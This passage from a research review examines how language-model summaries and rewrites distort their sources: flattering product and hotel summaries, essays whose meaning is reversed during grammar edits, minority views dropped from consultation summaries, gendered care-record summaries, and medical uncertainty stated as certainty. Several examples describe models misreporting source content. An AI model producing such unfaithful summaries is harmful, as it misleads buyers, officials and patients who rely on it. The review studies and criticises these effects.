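For GPT-3.5 the numerator of this fraction is 5.3 per cent. If 15 per cent of the reviews were negative and 75 per cent positive, the model would have softened 5.3/15, or 35 per cent, of the negative reviews and toned down 7.6/75, or 10 per cent, of the positive ones. A negative review would then be about three and a half times as likely to change as a positive one, even though the most common change in the table is from positive to neutral. If instead 40 per cent were negative and 40 per cent positive, the figures would be 13 per cent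 of the negative reviews and 19 per cent of the positive ones.

The July paper gives no count of sources by label, but one can calculate the ratio of positive to negative reviews above which each model changed negative reviews more often than positive ones. That ratio is 1.4 to 1 for GPT-3.5, 1.2 to 1 for Llama-3B, 1.8 to 1 for Llama-8B and 2.5 to 1 for Phi-3. Online ratings usually skew well toward positive, so the true ratio may be higher than these figures, although very long reviews could be an exception. If it is higher, the reviews would fit the mixture described earlier (a flatter line that also sits somewhat too high) better than pure flattening.

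### The purchase experiment

For the November version, Alessa and colleagues tested whether a change of tone affects what people buy by having 70 people read either original reviews or model-written summaries of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for readers of the original reviews (83.7 and 52.3 per cent in Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*). The abstract of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* says people were "32% more likely" to buy, but this is the difference in percentage points. In relative terms, they were about 60 per cent more likely. Readers of the summaries were also willing to pay 4.5 per cent more.

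The researchers chose items with extreme framing changes, in which a model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* describes a customer who took two stars off a headlamp and complained about its stiff headband and awkward charging port. The summary presented the headlamp as bright, versatile and ideal for camping.

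The experiment therefore shows how much such a change can affect purchases, but does not estimate the effect of an ordinary summary. For each of the four models in the July table, only about 4 per cent of review summaries went from neutral or negative to positive. If each of these had the full effect and no other summary had any, purchases across all reviews would rise by about 0.04 × 31.4, or 1.3 percentage points. The more common change from positive to neutral presumably discourages some buyers, but the experiment didn't include it.

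The summaries differed from the reviews in length as well as tone. Reading several paragraphs about a headband may make a person less keen on the headlamp, even if the paragraphs are fair. A third group, reading short summaries that kept the original tone, would have shown how much of the 31 points was due to brevity.

### Prompts and other remedies

Alessa and colleagues also tested 18 remedies, 15 of them for summaries. The simplest is a warning in the prompt to be an unbiased summariser and preserve the original sentiment.

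Another remedy, *weighted token decoding*, adjusts word probabilities as the model generates text. It multiplies the probabilities of negative words by 0.3, then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. If a model would write "disappointing" with probability 0.4 and "decent" with probability 0.6, the multiplication gives 0.12 and 0.60, and rescaling brings the probability of "disappointing" to 0.17. The method also doubles the weight of keywords from the middle of the source.

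Another remedy is to split the source into thirds, summarise each at about the same length and join the summaries. The table shows the framing-change fraction for these three remedies.

| Remedy | Llama-3B, reviews | Llama-3B, interviews | Llama-8B, reviews | Llama-8B, interviews | Phi-3, reviews | Phi-3, interviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.9% | 22.1% | 14.5% | 21.9% | 34.5% | 26.2% |
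| Warning in the prompt | 24.0% | 20.9% | 15.2% | 21.0% | 25.5% | 24.9% |
| Fewer negative words | 18.9% | 29.6% | 13.6% | 24.9% | 25.0% | 28.9% |
| Equal thirds | 20.7% | 29.4% | 15.1% | 26.6% | 22.6% | 27.8% |

For reviews, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of remedy. All 15 remedies made changes of tone more common in Llama-3B's summaries and less common in Phi-3's. The warning helped all three models with interviews, but only by about one percentage point, which may be chance.

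Almost every remedy, including ones that have little in common, made the summaries more similar to their sources and more reliant on the opening of the text, so something else about the summaries probably changed too. A difference in length could produce both effects. If the summaries written without a remedy were shorter, they are a poor baseline.

Weighted token decoding gave the best result for Llama-8B's reviews, as measured by the framing-change fraction. However, this fraction counts a happy review made neutral the same as an angry review made neutral, so a remedy can lower the total while making the positivity shift worse. For example, a model that avoids negative words will make a disappointed customer sound more satisfied. Anyone who uses such a remedy would need to measure positive and negative shifts separately.

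Some changes in tone may depend on where the praise and complaints appear in the text. Alessa and colleagues measured how similar each summary was to the beginning, middle and end of its source. In the November version, an average of 10.12 per cent of summaries were closer to the beginning than to the middle by more than a set margin. If a customer starts with praise and leaves the complaints for later, such a summary will be too favourable even if the model doesn't generally lean positive. Shuffling the source's sentences should remove this effect, but for Llama-8B it raised the share of changed reviews from 14.5 to 21.2 per cent. Perhaps a verdict is harder to recognise when it no longer comes at the end.

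### Hotel summaries and the positive default

Shopping and travel sites usually summarise many reviews together. Quan and Shen (2026) compared the AI summaries that TripAdvisor shows for 905 hotels in 21 American cities with 96,630 customer reviews of the same hotels from November 2024 to October 2025. Their slides, *Soft Deception by Design*, were filed with the US Federal Trade Commission.

The study measured sentiment with VADER, a program that adds up preset ratings for the emotional words in a text and converts the total into a score between −1 and +1. The AI summaries averaged 0.94 and the customer reviews averaged 0.71, a gap of 0.23. The gap was larger for hotels with few reviews and for hotels with low ratings, where it reached 0.45. The summaries therefore made hotels look better and more similar to one another.

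Quan and Shen suggest that training for helpful and engaging answers gives models a positive default, and that models fall back on it when there is little to go on. The weighted average from earlier can express this idea if the weight on the source depends on the number of reviews, n:

w = n / (n + k)

Here k measures how much reviews of the same hotel disagree relative to how much hotels really differ. Suppose k is 10, the default is +0.95 and a mediocre hotel's reviews average +0.30. With five reviews, w is 0.33 and the summary scores 0.73. With 107 reviews, the average number in the study, w is 0.91 and the summary scores 0.36.

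As with the cottage holiday, noise doesn't justify this pull, because the five guests' words are clear. Even if they weren't, ordinary shrinkage would pull each hotel toward the average of 0.71, making bad hotels look better and good ones look worse without changing the overall average. An average of 0.94 requires a pull toward a default well above the typical hotel.

The gap may owe a good deal to the way VADER calculates its scores, however. If s is the sum of the word ratings, the score is

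s / √(s² + 15)

so a text with many positive words soon gets close to 1. Suppose that each review contains four emotional words, rated +2 in a happy review and −2 in an unhappy one. A happy review then scores 0.90 and an unhappy one −0.90. A hotel with nine happy guests and one unhappy guest has an average of 0.72. Now take a perfectly balanced summary with ten emotional words, nine positive and one negative. Its sum is 16 and its score is 0.97. The gap is 0.25, slightly more than Quan and Shen found, and the summary isn't biased at all.

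The same calculation gives a gap of 0.54 when seven guests in ten are happy, 0.08 when all ten are, and zero when the guests are evenly split. The gap is small for excellent hotels and largest for middling ones. Quan and Shen found much the same curve, with a peak at 2.5 to 3 stars. It would be fairer to ask people whether each summary mentions complaints about as often as the guests did.

The calculation doesn't explain why hotels with few reviews had a larger gap, so this finding is better evidence for a positive default. But the larger gap could have another cause if TripAdvisor's summaries also draw on reviews from before November 2024, because the summaries of hotels with few recent reviews would then rest mostly on text that the researchers didn't collect.

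The slides are also consistent with the Amazon results, in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-3B made reviews more favourable about as often as less favourable. Alessa and colleagues gave each model one review at a time and wrote the prompts themselves, whereas TripAdvisor combines many reviews and may well ask its model for a friendly tone.

### Rewritten essays

People also ask models to improve their own writing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write without a language model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. Of these 55, 28 used it little or not at all for the text itself, and 27 relied on it heavily.

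Heavy use of language models was associated with a nearly 70 per cent increase in the number of essays that took no side. This increase is relative, so a rise from 30 to 51 per cent of essays, for example, would be a 70 per cent increase. Heavy users were also more likely to feel that the essay was less creative and not in their own voice.

The study randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong opinion about money and happiness may be more willing to let a model write for them, and their essays might have been neutral without it. There were also no earlier drafts to show what each person had meant to argue.

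Abdulhai and colleagues avoided both problems in a second study. They used 86 essays that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, for or against self-driving cars. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to compare the models' revisions with the students' own. Their instructions ranged from a general revision to minimal edits or grammar corrections only.

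To compare meanings, the researchers converted each essay into a list of numbers, so that essays with similar content lie close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions. The models' revisions moved them much further and all in roughly the same direction, whichever company had made the model, even when instructed to make minimal edits.

The revised essays fell in a region that contained none of the human essays. They had become more like one another but not more like a typical student essay. "Typical" is ambiguous here, because what is common in a model's writing may be quite different from what is common in people's. A model that rewrites a text in its default framing can make it more typical of model writing but less typical of human writing.

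Some edits reversed the student's meaning. One student wrote that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the statement that America was not ready, but added that this would be true only until the cars could be introduced efficiently enough to bring their advantages. These changes made the essay clearly more positive, and correcting the grammar did not require them.

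Another student favoured the cars but listed four objections, including that people would take time to learn the technology and that other industries would lose money. GPT-5-mini reduced these to a remark that the technology is imperfect and will need development and regulation. In the student's opening, it changed the death of an Arizona woman to a "fatal Arizona collision". A third student had joked about *Back to the Future*. Gemini replaced the film's title with "futuristic fiction" and ended the passage with the cars' "complex dual potential", a phrase that could describe almost any technology.

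The models also roughly doubled the use of both positive and negative language, which looks like the opposite of flattening. *CLEAR* (2025), an evaluation of arguments rewritten by language models, found instead that the revised arguments moved toward neutral, though both results can be true of the same essays.

An essay in favour of the cars might have five positive words and one negative, and an essay against them five negative words and one positive. If a model rewrites each to have seven words on its own side and five on the other, the totals of positive and negative words across the two essays both double, from six to twelve. Yet each essay becomes much less one-sided. Scored as positive words minus negative words, divided by their sum, the essay in favour falls from 0.67 to 0.17, and the essay against rises from −0.67 to −0.17.

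The models could instead have doubled the number of positive and negative words in each essay without changing the scores. The overall totals are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires comparing each essay with its own draft. In the examples from the 86 essays, the edits tended to make the essays more neutral or more positive about self-driving cars, which suggests that the rewriting also favoured one side.

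Abdulhai and colleagues looked for similar effects in peer review, where researchers assess each other's papers, using reviews from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine learning conference. An earlier analysis had estimated that language models generated or heavily edited 21 per cent of the reviews. Scores in that 21 per cent were on average one point higher than those in reviews written by people.

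The higher scores would be a positivity shift if the reviewers privately thought less of the papers, but nobody recorded their private opinions. Reviewers who have a model write their reviews may also be busier or more lenient than those who don't. Researchers could isolate the model's effect by giving models notes from reviewers who had already settled on a score, then checking whether the finished reviews implied higher scores.

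The models' reviews also focused less on whether a paper was clear and important, and more on whether others could reproduce the work, apply it or use it on a larger scale. A reviewer can ask for more evidence of scalability without understanding what is unusual about a paper, but judging its importance requires knowing what it adds to earlier work.

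## Minority opinions in public consultations

Governments often ask the public for comments before changing a rule. In the United States, an agency publishes its proposal, anyone can submit data or arguments, and courts expect the agency to respond to every significant comment. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million of these comments from 2016 to 2026, and they note that at least seven federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyse such comments.

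A one-page summary of thousands of comments leaves out most of what people wrote, and it can omit everyone who holds a particular view. Comments do influence the final rules. In 26 per cent of the cases where Spangher and colleagues could match a comment to a new provision, the agency had adopted the commenter's own wording.

### How much space a rare view should get

Suppose 1,000 people comment on a plan to close a road to cars, and 50 of them say the closure would cut off a dialysis clinic. In a ten-sentence summary, a proportionate share for this objection is half a sentence, which is enough to say "about one in twenty said patients could not reach the dialysis clinic". Writing "some residents raised concerns about access" instead is a typicality shift, because it replaces the specific objection with the usual complaint about road closures.

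Leaving the clinic out is harder to judge from one summary, since every summary has to omit something. But if a model omits views with this much support from 90 summaries in 100, it is under-representing them. Omissions also add up. If 500 people want cleaner air and the other 500 make ten different points, with 50 people making each, a summary that drops every group of 50 leaves out the views of half the respondents.

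Researchers have proposed several standards of fairness, which lead to different summaries. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) distinguishes giving each group space in proportion to its size from giving every group equal space. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) uses a rule from voting theory called justified representation. With n people and k places in the summary, any group of at least n/k people who share a view should get a place. Here n/k is 100, so the rule does not guarantee the 50 people a place.

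*Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes *equal coverage*, a standard under which a comment should have the same chance of matching a sentence in the summary whichever group it comes from. One sentence can match hundreds of comments that make the same point, so the summary doesn't need to repeat a point because a large group made it. A scoring guide in *WARP* (2026) goes further by giving higher scores to answers that include every viewpoint, even if rare opinions get disproportionate space.

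| Standard | Space for the 50 people in a ten-sentence summary |
| --- | --- |
| Proportional space | Half a sentence |
| Equal space | Five sentences, if the other 950 people count as one group |
| Justified representation | Nothing guaranteed |
| Equal coverage | One sentence, if the other 950 people make nine separate points |
| Every viewpoint included | At least a mention |

### What the deliberation study measured

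*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summaries of public opinion. The researchers chose ten questions, such as how to improve tipping and whether social media sites should require real names. For each question, 300 Americans wrote down their opinion. Five of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, then wrote 750 summaries of samples of these opinions.

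Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one of the questions and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their perspective. They also rated how informative and neutral it was and whether policymakers should use it, and compared it with a second summary. The models had not seen these people's opinions, so a low rating did not necessarily mean the summary was poor. The researchers used the ratings to train a judge, a small model that predicts the scores from one opinion and one summary. They then used the judge to score summaries from all 18 models against the opinions those summaries were based on.

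Researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions: whether current US tariff policy would have a positive or negative effect, and how AI had changed people's lives. They defined "minority" in two ways. Under one of the two definitions, an opinion counted only if the participant said it differed from that of most Americans.

The other was to look for unusual opinions automatically. A program converted the opinions into lists of numbers, as Abdulhai and colleagues did with essays, and grouped them by stance or topic. It then calculated a *local outlier factor* within each group:

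outlier factor = average density around the opinion's 20 nearest neighbours / density around the opinion itself

An opinion that lies outside a nearby cluster of opinions has a factor well above 1. For tariffs, the researchers selected the 10 per cent of opinions with the highest factors in each stance group.

The groups identified by the two definitions overlapped by less than 10 per cent. One participant who felt in the minority said only that they were unsure about tariffs and wanted more data, as did many others. A different participant used AI to help ferment kombucha but did not report being in a minority.

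The table shows how much lower the judge scored the summaries for minority opinions than for the rest, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Definition of minority | Tariffs | AI and daily life | All ten questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-identified | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 | Not tested |
| Outlier detection | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.036 |

For randomly chosen groups of the same size, the gap across all ten questions was only about 0.001. The gap for outliers varied little between models, from 0.031 to 0.040, so choosing a better model would not have helped much.

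The judge's scale maps eight rating points onto the range from 0 to 1, because it also had to accommodate the comparisons between summaries. A gap of 0.036 is therefore about 0.3 points on the original five-point scale, and 0.08 is about 0.6 points. An average gap of 0.3 points could mean that the summaries reflected every unusual opinion slightly less well, or that one in ten lost three points and the rest lost nothing, which would be much worse for the people who held those opinions.

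These gaps show that the summaries reflected minority opinions less well, but not that those opinions got less than their fair share. In a perfectly proportional ten-sentence summary, a view held by half the public would get five sentences and the clinic would get half a sentence, so the judge might well score that summary lower for the 50 people too. Outliers are also, by definition, unlike the other opinions, so a short text that fits the others will tend to fit them badly. The random groups rule out group size as the cause of the gaps, but they don't rule out this difference in opinion. As with the Amazon reviews, there were no human summaries for comparison.

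The judge is also only roughly accurate. Its scores for how well a summary reflected an opinion correlated with people's own scores at 0.47 on the ten original questions and only 0.20 on two new ones.

### Agreement on stance, disagreement on themes

An agency needs to do more than check whether a model correctly sorts comments into support and opposition, as Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) show in *When Models Disagree*. They gave four models 1,260 real comments on a federal rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food stamps. On 150 comments that people had labelled, all four models identified the stance correctly 93 to 96 per cent of the time on average.

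When the models named each comment's main argument, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced about 235 different themes on average, Llama-3.3-70B produced 162, and Mistral Medium, the most accurate on stance, produced 137. Some of the extra themes may be different names for the same argument, so a longer list isn't necessarily more faithful. But a summary based on Mistral's list would have fewer distinct arguments to draw on, and the stance check would not reveal this.

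The models agreed more when given a list of 17 categories written by experts, but Najera and colleagues argue that the list suppressed the differences in interpretation without resolving them. In a smaller test with 40 comments, a human annotator who saw all the models' labels often changed their own label to one that none of the models had suggested.

If a summary drifts toward the comments a model would predict about a rule, it may misrepresent some views more than others. Spangher and colleagues asked models to criticise proposed rules without showing them the public's comments. The criticisms were general and lacked the arguments from personal experience that people make. Most models agreed most often with government perspectives (up to 68 per cent of claims) and least often with labour unions (as little as 26 per cent). A summariser sees the comments, so its output should be less skewed,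 but the result suggests what its default framing might be.

### Asking the model to count first

In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) tried a remedy based on psychological research showing that people reason better about "10 out of 100 cases" than about abstract probabilities. They prompt the model to work out how many reviews are positive and how many are negative, then write a balanced summary that reflects those numbers.

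The researchers tested it on 900 sets of eight Amazon reviews and 900 sets of 30 political tweets. A third of the sets were evenly split, and the rest were split 75 to 25 in one direction or the other. Another model broke each summary into single opinions, and the researchers compared the mix of opinions with that in the source. The table shows the difference for reviews when the prompt also told the model to think step by step, before and after adding the instruction to count. A smaller difference means a fairer summary.

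| Model | Evenly split | Mostly positive | Mostly negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.35 → 0.30 | 0.16 → 0.13 | 0.54 → 0.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.29 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.10 | 0.45 → 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.31 → 0.29 | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.47 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.29 → 0.30 | 0.13 → 0.12 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 → 0.32 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.41 → 0.46 |

Counting helped the GPT models a little and made the smallest model worse. In one example, Llama-8B skipped the count and wrote that the product "has mixed reviews", while Llama-70B began by writing that four of the eight reviews were positive and four negative. Llama-70B did improve on the political tweets.

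The accuracy of the summaries depended much more on whether most reviews were negative or positive than on the prompt. Every model's summaries strayed three to four times further from the reviews when most reviews were negative than when most were positive. A bias toward praise would produce this pattern, and would mean that the summaries underrepresented the negative majority, but the score does not show whether they were too positive or too negative.

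Summaries were fairest when the researchers put the true counts in the prompt. This suggests an agency should count the comments separately before asking for a summary, especially since 1,000 comments are harder to count than eight reviews. But even correct totals for and against the road closure would not keep the dialysis clinic in the summary unless someone had made it a category.

Telling a model about the mix of opinions can also make its summaries less relevant. In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025) found that a prompt of this kind made three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters fairer overall. But when another model compared prompted and ordinary summaries from one of the three, Gemma 2, it rated the prompted summary less relevant more often than it rated it more relevant, by 51 percentage points.

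Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi had more success with preference training. They removed a tenth of the documents from the most over-represented or under-represented group, had the model summarise the rest, and trained it to prefer the fairest of the resulting summaries. This improved fairness without reducing quality, but it requires labelled documents and access to the model's parameters.

### Combining opinions before writing

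Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, take the decision about what the crowd thinks away from the model that writes the summary. Working with film reviews, they had a 72-billion-parameter model record whether each critic was positive or negative about seven aspects, such as plot, script and pacing. A formula then chose the overall set of verdicts that disagreed least with the critics:

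total disagreement = f(distance from critic 1, distance from critic 2, …)

Here f is a rule for combining the distances. If several sets of verdicts tied for the lowest total, the program averaged them. A language model then turned each verdict into a sentence and the sentences into a paragraph.

For comparison, the researchers had models combine the reviews directly, with a prompting method called Fusion-of-N. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 1 to 10 on whether they showed disagreements between critics (contrast) and whether they showed how common each opinion was (prevalence). The table shows the scores for direct combination, then those for combining the verdicts first.

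| Model | Contrast | Prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.18 → 6.42 | 1.31 → 6.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.25 → 6.79 | 3.52 → 6.96 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.68 → 6.63 | 6.87 → 6.80 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.36 → 6.71 | 6.67 → 6.93 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 → 5.13 | 6.83 → 6.23 |

The small Llama models improved greatly, partly because their direct summaries were often incomplete or unusable, and partly because a much larger model had already processed the reviews. GPT-5 did worse with the verdicts than with the reviews, perhaps because the verdicts leave out the critics' reasons.

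The method may not protect minorities as well as these scores suggest. Suppose nine critics like the pacing of a film and one does not. If f adds the distances, a positive verdict has a total disagreement of 1 and a negative verdict has 9, so the positive one wins. The formula is then a majority vote on each aspect, and it would drop the concern of the 50 people worried about the clinic before the model started writing. If f took the largest distance instead, both verdicts would score 1, and a single critic would be enough to make the result "mixed".

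When Aghaebe and colleagues read summaries for 50 films themselves, they found less suppression of minority views. However, they chose films for which the automatic scores differed clearly, and they tested only film reviews. When the aspects are fixed, the method also loses any point that doesn't fit one of them. That may be tolerable for film reviews, but it is a bigger problem in consultations, where people often write because officials have overlooked something.

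### The case for favouring the majority

One could object that a summary of a crowd should mainly describe what most people said. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* gives each view space in proportion to how common it is, on the grounds that a summary should keep the source's distribution of views. Giving rare opinions extra space can also mislead. If 950 people support the road closure and 50 oppose it, five sentences for each side would suggest that the town is evenly split. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) warns against treating fringe or harmful positions as just another point on the spectrum.

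Readers may assume that an opinion missing from a summary was also missing from the comments. Shandilya, Dash and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fairness for Whom?* that leaving an opinion out affects readers most, because they see only the summary. The six people in their survey could tell fair summaries of tweets from unfair ones, but they had first read all 50 original tweets, whereas an official who relies on a summary hasn't read the comments.

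The more the official trusts the summary, the more an omission can mislead her. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that somebody raised a problem with access to medical care, and believes that the model would mention such a problem nine times out of ten. If the summary doesn't mention one, she should lower her estimate to 0.05/0.55, or 9 per cent. But if the model mentions such problems only three times out of ten, the correct figure is 0.35/0.85, or 41 per cent, and she will be far too confident that the closure is safe for patients.

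The objection is mostly about how much space a rare view gets, and the reply is about whether it appears at all, so a writer can often address both by giving the view one clause and saying how many people held it. For example, "About 50 of the 1,000 said patients could not reach the dialysis clinic" reports the problem without exaggerating its support. This is harder when there are forty such views and only ten sentences. An agency could then attach a list of the rarer points with the number of people who made each. The list would also help it meet its duty to respond to significant comments, since a comment can be significant even if only one person made it.

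## Medical texts: care records, predicted outcomes and research findings

A medical or care record usually concerns one patient, and whoever reads a summary of it may decide how much help that patient gets. Some care services in Britain and the United States already use language models to summarize case notes, which can span decades. A social worker who takes over a case may have time to read little more than the summary.

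### One care record, two genders

Care services are supposed to allocate help by need, so two people with the same needs should get equivalent summaries. *Evaluating gender bias in Large Language Models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested this with notes from a London local authority in which social workers had described older people's needs. Rickman had Llama 3 correct each note's spelling and punctuation and then rewrite it with the gender reversed. For example, an 87-year-old Mrs Smith who could not move around her flat unaided became a Mr Smith of the same age with the same difficulty. Rickman excluded notes about domestic violence, pairs whose sentences no longer matched, and notes that made little sense after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. This left 617 pairs, 361 of them originally about women.

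Four models summarised both versions of every note at six maximum lengths, so each model produced 3,702 summaries per gender. BART and T5, both from 2019, served as benchmarks. The other two were Google's Gemma (7 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3 (8 billion), both from 2024.

Rickman rejected one of three sentiment programs because it scored the original notes differently for men and women. The other two scored Gemma's summaries of women as slightly more positive than its summaries of men, and showed no significant gap for Llama 3. However, the two programs' scores barely correlated (0.09), so counts of particular words are more informative.

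| Words about | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

The differences between Llama 3's summaries for men and women were small enough to be chance, and no single word was significantly more common for either gender. Gemma used 5 per cent more words about physical health for men than for women, 8 per cent more about mental health and 10 per cent more about appearance. The physical health difference is only about one extra word in every five or six summaries.

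A small average difference can hide large differences in a few cases. One man's summary listed a hospital admission after a fall and treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. For a woman with the same note, Gemma mentioned the fall and "subsequent health complications", a milder and more typical description. Another man was described as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", while a woman with the same note was described as independent "despite her limitations". Gemma used "despite" 753 times for women and 478 times for men, and "unable" 276 times for women and 373 times for men.

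Gemma also began many of the women's summaries by describing the document instead of the person. The word "text" appears 5,042 times in the women's summaries and 2,726 times in the men's. One summary opened with a statement that the text described Mrs Smith's current situation and healthcare needs, while the man's version reported a serious fall and a broken bone in his neck. The woman's sentence would fit almost any record in the collection, so it is an extreme typicality shift. These openings may also explain part of the difference in health words, because they take up space in a short summary.

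The gap between Gemma's summaries for women and men could come from illnesses omitted from the women's summaries or added to the men's. To find out which, Rickman searched the notes and summaries for 54 medical terms. Across all four models, a summary named a condition that was absent from the note only 18 times in about 1.6 million chances. The gap therefore comes mainly from omission, so the women's summaries are more positive than the women's own notes as well as more positive than the men's summaries.

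The test, like the charts that compared life-story summaries by race and gender, can miss a shift that affects everyone equally, so Llama 3's result doesn't rule out such a shift.

The older models sometimes made women sound worse. BART added to one woman's summary that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", which did not appear in the man's summary. T5 called a woman dishevelled where the man was "fine". Even Gemma used "happy" more often for men (387 times) than for women (272). Rickman got similar results for Gemma and Llama 3 with about 400 synthetic case notes, but both are small models by current standards. The study is better evidence of how much models can differ than of how a model would perform in a care service today.

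### Predicting who dies

Patients and doctors also ask models to predict outcomes, such as whether somebody will survive. In an early test, *Unmasking and Quantifying Racial Bias of Large Language Models* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used published case reports on 183 patients who had died after treatment. A model deleted the sentences about each patient's condition towards the end, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then had to complete the report and choose between "Patient died" and "Patient lived". GPT-3.5 correctly predicted death in 59 per cent of cases and GPT-4 in 31 per cent.

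If every answer other than "died" was "lived", GPT-3.5 predicted survival 41 per cent of the time and GPT-4 69 per cent. But GPT-4 often gave no definite answer. When Yang and colleagues asked it how long patients would stay in hospital, 38 per cent of its answers were inconclusive. If the same share of its answers about survival were inconclusive, it predicted survival only about 30 per cent of the time, roughly as often as it predicted death.

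Yang and colleagues concluded that both models' predictions were too optimistic, and suggested that preference training steers models toward outcomes such as full recovery. However, the test included no survivors, so a model that predicted death for everybody would have scored 100 per cent, and a sensible forecaster could have scored badly. The 183 deaths came from a pool of 1,670 case reports, so about 11 per cent of the patients had died. If a patient's symptoms and treatment are five times as common among those who die as among those who live, the odds of death are 5 × 11/89, or about 0.62, which is a probability of 38 per cent. The best single guess is still that the patient lived, but that guess would be wrong for every patient in this test.

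In a more recent study that included patients who survived, *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol short descriptions of patients with five types of cancer, taken from two large collections of records. They compared its survival estimates with those of statistical models trained on the same collections. For the most common form of lung cancer, GPT-5.6 Sol's average error in one collection was 2.35 years, compared with 2.16 years for the statistical model.

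GPT-5.6 Sol's average predictions were close to the real survival rates for the first three years in one collection and the first five in the other. After that, they were increasingly pessimistic for nearly all the cancers. One possible reason is that treatment has improved and much of the published text the model learned from describes earlier patients.

The model was also worse than the trained ones at predicting which of two patients would die sooner. For prostate cancer in one collection, it ordered about 75 per cent of comparable pairs correctly, compared with 82 per cent for the trained model. Flattening by the weighted average described earlier would not explain the worse ranking, because it moves every prediction part of the way toward the same point and so leaves the order unchanged. The poor ranking suggests that the model gave some details too much or too little weight.

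Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, classed 14 of 16 recent models as optimistic and only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as pessimistic. They invented 60 situations, ten of them about health, and asked each model for the probability of a good outcome and, separately, of the matching bad one. Their score, in percentage points, is

score = P(good) − (100 − P(bad))

The score is the sum of the percentage chances a model gives for recovery and for no recovery, minus 100, and a positive score counts as optimistic. A model that gives a patient a 60 per cent chance of recovering and a 50 per cent chance of not recovering scores +10. A model that gives 50 per cent for recovery and 60 per cent for no recovery also scores +10, although it rates no recovery as more likely. A positive score may therefore mean only that a model overestimates the probability of whichever outcome the question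 mentions.

In the same study's control test, every model correctly repeated the probability when the description of a situation stated it. A model that predicts unknown outcomes badly may therefore still report known ones accurately.

### "Possible pneumonia"

Much of what doctors write in clinical notes is uncertain. A doctor who writes "possible pneumonia" may want another scan, while "pneumonia" may lead straight to treatment. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, studied what happens to such qualifications in 1,200 hospital documents. A program marked 9,184 findings and the words showing how sure the doctor was, such as "no evidence of", "likely", "possible" or "unclear". Three models then summarised each document for another clinician and rewrote it in plain language for patients.

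When the models kept a finding, they preserved its level of certainty less than half the time. In 38 to 45 per cent of cases, they dropped the qualifying word and stated the finding as definite. They made a finding less certain in only about 2 per cent of cases. The table shows the results per 100 findings given to Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without an instruction to keep uncertain statements uncertain and add nothing new. The remaining findings changed in other ways.

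| Task | Kept with the same certainty | Stated as definite | Missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient version | 11 | 15 | 67 |
| Patient version, with instruction | 16 | 15 | 63 |
| Clinician summary | 24 | 23 | 45 |
| Clinician summary, with instruction | 42 | 17 | 32 |

Patients therefore got fewer findings than clinicians, and more of the findings they got sounded definite when they weren't. Turning "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia" makes the news sound worse, while leaving the pneumonia out makes it sound better. Du and colleagues did not measure tone, so their study shows that uncertainty was lost but not that the tone became more positive. A standard measure of similarity in meaning gave all the versions about the same score, much as one did when a model replaced "ableism" with "discrimination".

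*Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) found high factual accuracy and an appropriate clinical tone. Most errors were subtle distortions or over-interpretations. Recent evidence doesn't suggest that models routinely make bad medical news sound cheerful. However, the summaries varied more in completeness, and omissions could make a summary more positive than its source.

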